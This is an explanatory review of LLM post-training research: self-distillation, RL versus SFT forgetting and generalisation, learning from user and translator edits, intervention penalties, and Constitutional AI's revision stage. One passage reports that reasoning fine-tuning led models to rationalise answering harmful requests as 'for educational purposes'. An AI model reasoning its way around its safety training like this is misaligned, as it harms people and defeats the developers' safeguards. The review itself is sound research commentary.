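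| Training | Feedback | Text | Programming | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | Score | Student's | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SFT | Error reports and solutions | Prompted model's | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| SDPO | Error reports and solutions | Student's | 48.8 | 42.4 |

The type of feedback and the source of the samples both mattered, by similar amounts. When the student trained on its own text, replacing scores with detailed feedback raised its result by 7.6 points. With detailed feedback in both cases, training on the student's own text instead of the prompted model's successful answers added 6.1 points. A difference in teachers probably doesn't explain the 6.1-point gap. The SFT answers came from the model before training, whereas SDPO's teacher improves along with the student, but SDPO with a frozen teacher also reached 48.8% at its best.

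SDPO still did better than GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its token rewards into one number for the whole answer, so its gain did not depend entirely on locating errors. In that version, the student trains on a scored sample, but the score reflects the content of the error message as well as whether the program passed.

Self-distillation requires a model that can use feedback. SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

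Di and colleagues list methods, including one by Shenfeld and others from 2026, that give the self-teacher other kinds of extra information, such as demonstrations or reasoning traces. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a variant in which the model rewrites its answer after a critique, then trains on the rewrite so that it can produce it on the first attempt. The model therefore learns from a solution it might rarely have reached without the critique.

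However, a better-informed teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that common self-distillation objectives can settle on worse policies even when the teacher earns more reward than the student. The paper proposes an alternative that still uses the student's own text but trains with forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as forward KL. With this objective, and under certain local assumptions, moving towards a better teacher always raises the student's expected reward.

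### Why RL tends to forget less

Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with SFT and with RL on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept much more of their earlier performance.

To find the cause, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simplified version of REINFORCE trained the student on its own fresh answers, while SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO, used answers from other sources. Only GRPO and SimPO also learned from wrong answers, which GRPO did by lowering their probability. The student forgot less with the two methods that used its own answers, and those two gave similar results. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. The simplified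 REINFORCE gave correct answers a weight of 1 and ignored the rest, which makes it SFT on the student's fresh correct answers, so the student doesn't need graded feedback or negative examples to retain its abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. They tested this with a small network that had to output any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the original network assigns probability 0.5 to 2, 0.1 to 4, and the rest to odd digits. Keeping only its correct answers raises these probabilities to 0.83 for 2 and 0.17 for 4, and the KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is 0.51. An outside labeller who always writes 4 is also always right, but imitating those labels gives a divergence of 2.3. Training on a teacher's samples can therefore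 move a model much further from its starting point than training on its own correct samples.

A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this toy task and 71% in the language models. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers trained on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. On-policy data is therefore one way to find a solution close to the original model, but suitable text from other sources can also work.

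Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ruled out other explanations in *Retaining by Doing*. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one task at a time. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

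| Trained task | SFT on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison with other attempts, often learned less but also forgot little. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

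The researchers then made SFT progressively more on-policy. The student still forgot far more than with RL when it trained on correct answers it had generated before training. When it instead trained on new answers generated at the start of each pass through the data, it reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Developers may therefore not need to generate new answers at every training step.

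This result fits less well with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Correct answers from the original model are, in theory, the closest solution available, so training on them should have caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues also report that the divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, reduced the forgetting, but the student then gained less on the new task.

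### The same teacher, with different text

Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered much more than the source of the text. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students to match 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical questions, science questions and Countdown. They varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate independently, and kept everything else the same.

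The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the text. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy.

These results seem to contradict the earlier studies, but the experiments used different kinds of feedback. When a critic only checks whether an answer is correct, many different policies can get the highest score, and training on the student's own samples leads it to one close to where it started. A distillation student has to match a particular teacher, so using its own samples doesn't give it a closer target. That could explain why on-policy data reduced forgetting in RL but not in distillation, though none of these studies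 tested this directly.

The direction of KL had a larger effect on accuracy. Forward KL gave 71 to 73% across both learning rates and both sources of text, while reverse KL gave 35 to 72%. The gradients help explain this. The forward-KL gradient for a token's raw output value is the difference between the two models' probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. The reverse-KL gradient contains a log-ratio that can become very large when the student gives high probability to a token to which the teacher gives almost none. It is also close to zero for tokens to which the student gives very low probability, even if the teacher gives them high probability. Reverse KL therefore depends more on whose text the student is trained on, and it worked better with the student's own.

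The answers in these experiments averaged about 100 tokens, which gave errors little room to build up. In a single set of runs on mathematics problems with answers about six times as long, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best result. DAgger's advantage with software agents also came from much longer tasks.

### Does SFT only memorise?

The best-known claim about generalisation comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with a changed rule in each. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, with jacks, queens and kings counting as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time.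 SFT and RL both started from a model that had already had some SFT. Card scores are the percentage of games solved, and navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps.

| Test with the changed rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown in images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
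| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT made the model worse on every changed rule, and in navigation it almost destroyed an ability the model already had. But feedback was not the only difference between SFT and RL. The RL model could also revise its answer after a message from a checking program. In the text card game, RL gained 5.99 points on the changed rule with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.48 with one. RL also failed completely on this game without the initial SFT, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score.

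SFT's failure may also have come from a shortcut in the training data. If every example states the same rule, a student can imitate the answers without using the instruction. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the instructions during training removes much of the problem, and that adding written-out reasoning helps with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL baselines. The RL models in the original study also trained on a single rule, so RL may still be less prone to this shortcut.

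Another possible reason is that researchers stopped SFT too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter student trained on about 20,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model, without ever training on its own text or receiving scores as feedback. After one pass through the data, it had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere, and it had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on difficult science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%.

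Given the same data, weaker students produced longer answers but gained little or even got worse. They seem to have learned only the style of reasoning, while the stronger ones learned habits such as checking and backtracking. But training also made the stronger students more likely to reason their way into answering harmful requests, for example by deciding that the answer was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much less when the training solutions had no long reasoning. A student can therefore learn to reason more generally while getting worse at other things its developers want.

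*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the gap as a data problem, in models that process images, and proposes to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples. The amount of data may matter more. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL often trains on eight answers per problem, while SFT trains on one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct answer per problem, but came close with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had found. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match RL's total, closed the gap. SFT imitated the incorrect answers just as it did the correct ones, and the researchers suggest that the incorrect answers still contained useful steps.

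The source of the text also mattered. In the smaller comparison, answers from an RL-trained version of the student led to better generalisation than answers from a stronger model. In the larger one, the best set took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger model, and a student that imitated this set did better than the RL-trained model. RL was still needed to produce most of those answers.

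RL's lead in general reasoning in this study may partly reflect how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that usually offers ten options, the RL model scored 45.7% and the student that imitated the stronger model in the smaller comparison scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the student was probably answering in a form that the test program couldn't read. That one test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between their twelve-test averages.

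A direct test confirmed one advantage of on-policy data, which was better performance on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues tested students that had learned Countdown with three numbers on a harder version with four. Students that had trained on more of their own text scored 10 to 15% higher, with both forward and reverse KL. Since all the students had the same teacher, neither the feedback nor the amount of data explains the difference. But after further RL on four-number problems, the advantage was no longer reliable, and the best students were ones that had trained on the teacher's text.

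*Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a 4-billion-parameter student. After the same amount of RL, students first trained with on-policy distillation scored 38.5 to 43.1% on a set of mathematics and science tests, while those first trained with SFT scored 33.4 to 36.8%. Both groups had started RL at similar levels. However, the SFT students saw only the text of the teacher's correct solutions, while the distilled students received the teacher's probability for every token in their own text. Because the two groups again differed in both the source of the text and the feedback, the advantage may not come from the student's own text alone.

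### What scores still contribute

When the text comes from the same source, scores have no clear advantage over corrections in retention or generalisation. SFT can retain old abilities about as well as RL if it uses fresh or well-chosen text, and it can generalise about as well if it uses enough varied text. When both kinds of feedback were given on the student's own programs, the more detailed kind worked better, at least for models strong enough to use it.

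The advantage of scores is that they don't tie the student to what a teacher can do. Acikgoz and colleagues used RL to raise their student's accuracy to 38.5%, close to the 42.1% of its 14-billion-parameter teacher, and then distilled the teacher into it. Imitating the teacher undid some of what the student had learned from scores, lowering its accuracy to 28.4% even though its token probabilities became more like the teacher's.

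A larger teacher didn't solve this problem. Students reached 32.7% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 29.3% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Training the 14-billion-parameter teacher with RL first did help, raising its own accuracy to about 57% and its student's from 29.2% to 42.2%. Adding a short period of SFT for the student before distillation raised the student's accuracy to 43.8%. Here, the student learned through token-level feedback an ability that the teacher had gained from scores.

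Nearly all these experiments measure correct answers, which reveal little about whether a student has adopted a critic's values. A small test by Piskorz and colleagues comes closer. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and trained students that normally answered in English. Almost all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL. This is probably because even this teacher predicts that an answer begun in English will continue in English, so training on that text does little to push the student towards Spanish. Using the student's own text with reverse KL is therefore useful for keeping a teacher's incidental habits out of the student, but the student could also miss a preference that the teacher shows only in how it begins its own answers.

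## What does a human edit tell a model about what the person wants?

People who use writing assistants and coding tools edit the model's drafts because they need the result, so the companies that run these tools can collect corrections without paying anyone to give feedback. Each record contains the request, the model's draft and the person's final version, but rarely the reason for the edits.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer can use the same edit in three ways. The student can learn to imitate the edited text through SFT. The edited text can also be the preferred half of a pair for DPO, with the draft as the rejected half. Or the developer can treat the amount of editing as a penalty and use reinforcement learning to train the student to reduce it.

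They calculate the edit cost by counting the fewest words a person would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn the draft into the edited text, then dividing by the number of words in the draft. In the supplier email, the editor replaced eight words with twelve, which takes eight substitutions and four insertions, so the result is 12/18, or about 0.67. Adding a missing "not" to a draft of the same length would score only 0.06, although it might matter far more.

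The three readings disagree most when a person fixes only part of a draft. Suppose the editor deletes the accusation but doesn't bother to add the deadline. As a target, the new email teaches the student to leave deadlines out. As a preference, the edit is still correct, because the new email is better than the draft. As a cost, the edit makes the draft look better than a full correction would have, because the editor changed less of it.

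### Why imitation can stop short of the ideal

Misra and colleagues analyse partial edits with a simple model of users. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy, which keeps editing costs low without moving too far from the model that wrote the drafts. They assume a balance condition:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

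The first assumption is that if the ideal policy would write version B four times as often as version A, users turn A into B four times as often as they turn B into A. The second is that, whatever the draft, a user produces the ideal policy's most likely text, $y^*$, with probability at least $\gamma$.

Under these assumptions, editing brings the student's output closer to the ideal. The distance $D$ here is total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. Balance means that edits between any two texts cancel out when the drafts already come from the ideal policy, so editing those drafts leaves their distribution unchanged. For a student at distance $D$, a share $1 - D$ of its drafts matches the ideal distribution, and it still matches after editing. Users turn at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the other drafts into $y^*$. They would do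 the same to the part of the ideal distribution that the student misses, so that fraction now matches too. Writing $q \circ \pi$ for the distribution of texts after users edit the drafts of policy $\pi$, the result is

$$\|q \circ \pi - \pi^*\|_{\text{TV}} \;\leq\; (1 - \gamma)\,\|\pi - \pi^*\|_{\text{TV}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, a distance of 0.5 becomes at most 0.4.

The same inequality shows the limit of imitation. SFT on edits teaches the student the distribution of edited texts, which may still be 0.4 away from the ideal. More edits of the same kind reduce sampling error but not this distance. To get closer, the developer would have to collect edits of the new student's drafts, which could bring the distance down to 0.32. At that rate, it would take 11 rounds to guarantee a distance below 0.05.

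The condition on $\gamma$ is hard to meet in ordinary writing because it concerns one exact text. An editor might improve every email and almost never produce that wording. A realistic $\gamma$ may therefore be close to zero, which would make the inequality's guarantee very weak even if the edits help a great deal.

Preference learning avoids this problem. Let $c(x,y)$ be the average cost of editing draft $y$, and let $\beta$ be the weight on staying close to the original model. If a draft and its edited version are $y$ and $y'$ in some order, the balance condition implies that the probability of $y'$ being the edited version is

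$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This has the same form as the usual model of human comparisons, and $\gamma$ doesn't appear in it. A small edit in the right direction is as valid as a complete rewrite. Preference learning instead needs coverage, meaning that the recorded pairs must include the kinds of difference that separate good policies from bad ones. If users never edit the greeting, the pairs can't show which greeting they prefer.

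In cost learning, the developer trains a model to predict how much editing any draft would need, then trains the student to write drafts with a low predicted cost. The proof for this method requires a cost function simple enough to learn and a reference model that already writes the ideal texts reasonably often. It doesn't use the balance condition or $\gamma$. The number of edits the method needs grows with the average of $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ over the reference model's drafts. Suppose the ideal policy writes a certain text half the time. If the reference model writes it 1% of the time, that text adds $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$ to the average. At 0.1%, it adds 250.

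The cost can also be misleading, because a person who accepts a poor draft to save time records a cost of zero. The proof assigns each draft the highest cost consistent with the data, so that the student doesn't learn to favour drafts whose low cost is only a guess. That is impractical to compute for a large model, so Misra and colleagues analysed cost learning but didn't run it.

### Thorough and partial editors

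They did test the other two readings, on summaries and emails. The student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The users were also language models, at first Qwen 3 32B. They had a hidden list of preferences for each kind of document, such as bullet points for one and a question-and-answer format for another. A thorough editor applied every preference on the list, while a partial editor applied a random selection. Each editor produced 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails.

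The table gives the average editing cost on 200 new requests, so lower is better. The test always used the thorough editor, and the column headings show who edited the training data. "Combined" means adding the SFT and DPO losses. "Switching" means trying all three trained models on the new requests and increasingly using the one whose drafts need the least editing.

| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
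|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it reduced the amount of editing needed by almost half with thorough training edits and by almost nothing with partial ones. On emails, thorough edits also helped more, but the difference was small. DPO did equally well with both kinds of email edits, which is also consistent with the theory.

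The theory doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. This is possibly because DPO only trains the student to rank the edited text above the draft. If the edited text was already very unlikely, training can reduce the loss by making the draft less likely, and the student can end up writing something else. The students trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens, and the researchers cut off this repetition before measuring costs. Adding the SFT loss directly trains the student to write text like the edits, which may be why the combination worked so well on summaries. The combination didn't help on emails with partial edits, perhaps because the result is sensitive to the relative weight of the two losses.

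Most of the pattern held when the researchers tested the same students with Llama 3.3 70B as the user. But after training on partial edits of summaries, SFT and DPO scored about the same, at 0.77 and 0.78, so DPO's advantage with partial edits is well supported only for emails.

One of the combined student's failures on summaries suggests that it learned a format from the edits without learning when to use it. The user wanted a summary with foreshadowing and emojis, but the student wrote questions and answers, a format the user liked for a different kind of document.

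Simulated users make this easier than it would be with people, because every edit followed from a written list that never changed. Results from real conversations are less encouraging, although they concern users' replies to a model rather than edits. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on what users' replies showed they had wanted, such as a clarification. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

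### Translators' corrections

Translation companies have used human edits for much longer. A translator corrects a machine's draft, which the industry calls post-editing. The usual practice is to discard the draft and use the corrected version for SFT. To examine what a model learns from post-edits, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a multilingual model on 7,000 post-edited translations from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian.

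On German, SFT raised the probability of both the corrected translations and the faulty drafts, although the model never trained on the drafts. A draft and its correction usually share most of their words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other. The table shows how often each model gave the correction a higher average probability per token than the draft, on test sentences that translators had changed. IPO (identity preference optimization) is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts.

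| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% | 63.0% |

SFT's small gain on German could be due to chance, but preference training made a clear difference there. On Russian, SFT's score fell, though the test set is too small for any of the Russian differences in the table to be reliable.

Preference training alone was not enough, however. The original model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the sentence it was given, and it scored 65.1 out of 100 on an automatic measure of Russian translation quality. IPO raised the score only to 72.9, while SFT raised it to 93.6 and SFT followed by IPO raised it to 94.4. Ranking one translation above another doesn't teach a model to translate if it rarely produces either. In both languages, the best results came from SFT followed by some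 form of preference training.

A post-edit also reflects the system that wrote the draft. In *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon wanted to improve a newer, stronger translation model using post-edits of an older system's output. They compared about 24,000 English–Hindi post-edits with the output of both systems. The post-edit was closer to the old system's draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to the new model's translation in 23.7%. Because translators had corrected the old drafts rather than starting again, their versions were better than the new model's in a few respects and worse in most others.

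The researchers selected edits that replaced formal Hindi with the conversational style their guide required, or that simplified grammar and punctuation. SFT on these edits raised the model's BLEU score against the post-edits by 8.4 points, but the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks rose by only 1.8 points, and the share that passed the style check by only 2.0. The model had learned to produce text that looked like the post-edits, including the old system's vocabulary, but very little of the style the edits were meant to teach. DPO lowered the overall pass rate by 0.4 points.

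Dhaipule and colleagues' own method uses the pair to show the student what to avoid. It lowers the probability of both the old draft and the post-edit, but lowers the draft's more. A second part penalizes the student for becoming less likely to write its original translation, and a third limits how far its predictions can shift at each token. The overall pass rate rose by 14.9 points with all three parts, by 7.4 without the token-level limit, and hardly at all with any one part alone. A language model checked the translations, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller set. The student's BLEU score was slightly lower than before training, so a developer who judged success by similarity to the edits would have rejected the best model. However, that model made more accuracy errors, mostly by leaving short passages untranslated.

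The method suits old edits that are worse overall than what the student already writes. When the edited text is better in every respect, as in the supplier email, imitation makes more sense.

### Marking phrases and giving reasons

An editor can also supply part of the missing information directly. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight the phrases they liked or disliked in long answers and to choose reasons from a list. The model that had written each answer then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, from left to right. This turned 277 answers into chains of improved versions, with 1,303 single edits in total.

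The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different subsets of this data. Four people then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table shows the results as Elo ratings.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1383 |
| SFT on the final versions | | 1377 |
| Human choice between two separate answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
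| Original answer and its final version | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1,303 | 1634 |

Training the model to imitate the improved answers brought no improvement, but training it to prefer them to the originals had a large effect. Using the final versions gave a lead of 147 points over using ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. Using every intermediate step added a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. An answer and its revision differ mainly in the things a person complained about, whereas two separate answers usually differ in many ways, and each may be better in some of them.

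The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The models trained on edits had first gone through SFT on the final versions, and they were trained with a different loss from the model trained on ordinary comparisons. But SFT alone brought no gain, so it probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

Annotators took only 9% longer to mark phrases and give reasons than to choose between two answers, because they had to read both answers carefully either way. Different annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same phrases. CH-Wang and colleagues don't see this as disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault. An unmarked phrase is therefore weak evidence of approval, and the same is probably true of the words that an editor leaves alone.

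Small edits can also cause DPO to fail. With pairs that differed by a single step, training sometimes collapsed completely, and a loss designed for very similar texts worked better. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a likely cause, called likelihood displacement, in which the preferred text becomes less probable even as the loss improves. In its experiments with single-word answers, when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one.

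### Working out the reason

A model can try to infer the reason for an edit when the user doesn't state one. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CIPHER, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user makes more than a minor edit, the model, GPT-4, writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores this description with the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

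GPT-4 again simulated the users, who had different preferences for different kinds of document. The next table shows the total amount of editing over 200 rounds, measured in tokens. For methods tested in several versions, it gives the range.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents | 57,915–65,218 | 24,562–26,852 |
| Showing the model similar past edits | 38,560–39,734 | 30,949–32,405 |
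| CIPHER | 32,974–37,637 | 8,391–12,634 |
| Telling the model the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

At its best, CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. Showing the model the edits helped much less, and on emails it didn't help at all. A stated reason therefore seems to carry over to new documents better than examples of changes do. But the experiment favours this approach, because every edit came from a short written preference, and a person's reasons may be harder to put into a phrase.

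Inferring a single preference for all documents made summaries worse than not learning at all. The emoji summary that came out as questions and answers is the same kind of mistake, since the inferred preference may be right for some documents but wrong for the one being summarized.

Even CIPHER often inferred the wrong preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was more similar to the true one than to the preferences for other kinds of document. This was true in 36 to 57% of cases, compared with 20 to 25% for guessing. The version that needed the least editing on emails also had the lowest accuracy, at 36%. A system can therefore reduce the need for edits without correctly identifying what the user wants, although the similarity measure is crude and the results varied between runs. CIPHER also fell short in a small test where three people edited outputs to fit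 stated preferences. Its outputs needed about twice as much editing as those of a model that knew the preferences.

### What else could the editor have done?

An edit says more about its reason when one considers the alternatives. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), the researchers treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less rationally. If $r$ is what the person values and $C$ is the set of options, the probability of choosing $c$ is

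$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(c')\big)}$$

where $\beta$ here measures how reliably the person picks the best option. A model can then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice to the values.

What a model can infer from an edit depends on the options the editor had. Suppose the editor of the supplier email either dislikes blame or wants the deadline in writing, and that $\beta r$ is 2 for a text that satisfies the editor's wish and 0 for one that doesn't. If the only options are the draft and the edited version, the edit has a probability of 88% under either wish, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Now suppose the editor could also have written "The parts have not arrived yet," which avoids blame but gives no deadline. An editor who only dislikes blame would then choose the edit 47% of the time, and one who wants the deadline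 would choose it 79% of the time. If the two wishes were equally likely at first, the edit raises the probability that the editor wanted the deadline to 63%.

Jeon and colleagues use "improvement" for a choice between the original and the new version, and "correction" for a choice among all the changes the person could have made. DPO treats an edit as an improvement. Treating it as a correction extracts more information but is riskier, because nobody observes which alternatives the person had in mind. If the milder sentence never occurred to the editor, the calculation above is wrong. The person also chooses which type of feedback to give. Someone who deletes a draft and starts again, for example, has decided that it wasn't worth editing.

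Real edits can reveal a standard that applies beyond the edited texts. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 paragraphs that a language model had written and professional writers had edited. The models were trained to recognise the edited version or predict its quality score. The best one matched human judgements 74% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, most of them from datasets not used in training. Leading language models of the time did barely better than guessing.

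The researchers then used the reward model to choose among several revisions of new drafts. Experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores indicated a large difference in quality. Part of this ability could come from recognising machine-written prose, since every training pair contrasted a machine's draft with a human revision. But the benchmark also includes pairs written entirely by people and pairs written entirely by machines.

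### The decision to step in

When a person takes over from a robot or a self-driving car, the timing is also evidence of what the person wants. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, and a model that imitates the correction learns to brake hard instead of learning to avoid the situation.

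Their method therefore treats the intervention as a score. The action just before a person steps in gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to act so that nobody needs to intervene. The person's actions can remain in the training data, but the method doesn't require the student to copy them.

In one simulated task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a given position. The table compares this method with the best of several DAgger variants, for teachers of different ability. Scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100.

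| Teacher's own score | Best DAgger variant | Interventions as penalties | The same, with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 79 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

The weaker the teacher, the greater the advantage of learning from the decision to intervene. Random interventions gave much worse results, so the benefit came from the timing. In this simulation, the weak teachers still had good timing because a separate, more accurate value function decided when they stepped in. Results got worse as that function became less accurate. The method can therefore use a teacher who can't do the task well, as long as the teacher can recognise when the task is going badly. With a real person supervising a robot arm, the student learned to insert a tightly fitting peg with 100% success and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

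People don't always intervene when a robot is failing, so their timing is less reliable than the simulation assumes. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people. They trained one model to prefer the corrected movement to the one it replaced, and another on how the robot's behaviour had changed just before the person stepped in. The corrected movements were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and the moments beforehand were useful for predicting when a person would intervene. Using both signals worked well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

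## What does constitutional revision teach that scoring by the same principles does not?

Edits rarely come with a reason, but in constitutional revision a written principle supplies one in advance. A model criticises its own answer under the principle and rewrites it, and a developer trains a student model on the rewrite. A model can also use a principle to choose the better of two answers, which gives the developer a score instead of a correction. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used both methods in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which makes it the closest historical comparison between them.

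"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes an attempt to train an assistant that would refuse to help with harm, without using human labels for harmful answers. The only human guidance about harm was a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

### Draft, critique and rewrite

The revision stage begins with a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful, so it usually goes along with harmful requests. The stage works as follows:

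1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The developer picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer under it. The model writes that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites its answer to deal with the criticism, and now advises against the idea.
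4. The rewrite replaces the earlier answer, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four rewrites.
5. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on each prompt followed directly by a rewrite, using the rewrites from all four rounds.

Bai and colleagues had about 183,000 of these prompts, which produced about 731,000 rewrites. They added about 271,000 ordinary answers from the helpful model to keep the student useful. The student in step 5 wrote none of this text, so the whole stage is off-policy SFT.

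### A choice between two answers

The scoring stage takes over the student that the revision stage produced:

1. The student writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. Another language model reads both answers along with a randomly chosen principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model on these probabilities, together with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness.
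4. Reinforcement learning trains the student to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The principles here came from a separate list of 16. For revision, the model is told to remove, say, toxic or illegal content, whereas for scoring it is asked which answer is less harmful, or which a wise and friendly person would more likely give. The two stages therefore applied similar principles with different wording.

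### Where the principle drops out

Neither stage shows the student a principle. In the revision stage, the fine-tuning data contains the prompt and the rewrite, but not the draft, the principle or the critique. Let $y^0$ be the draft, $c$ the principle and $k$ the critique. A student that learned this data perfectly would write an answer $y$ with probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^0,\,c,\,k}\big[\,p(y \mid x, y^0, c, k)\,\big]$$

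which averages over every draft, principle and critique that could have led to a rewrite. The student can only work out a principle from what the rewrites have in common.

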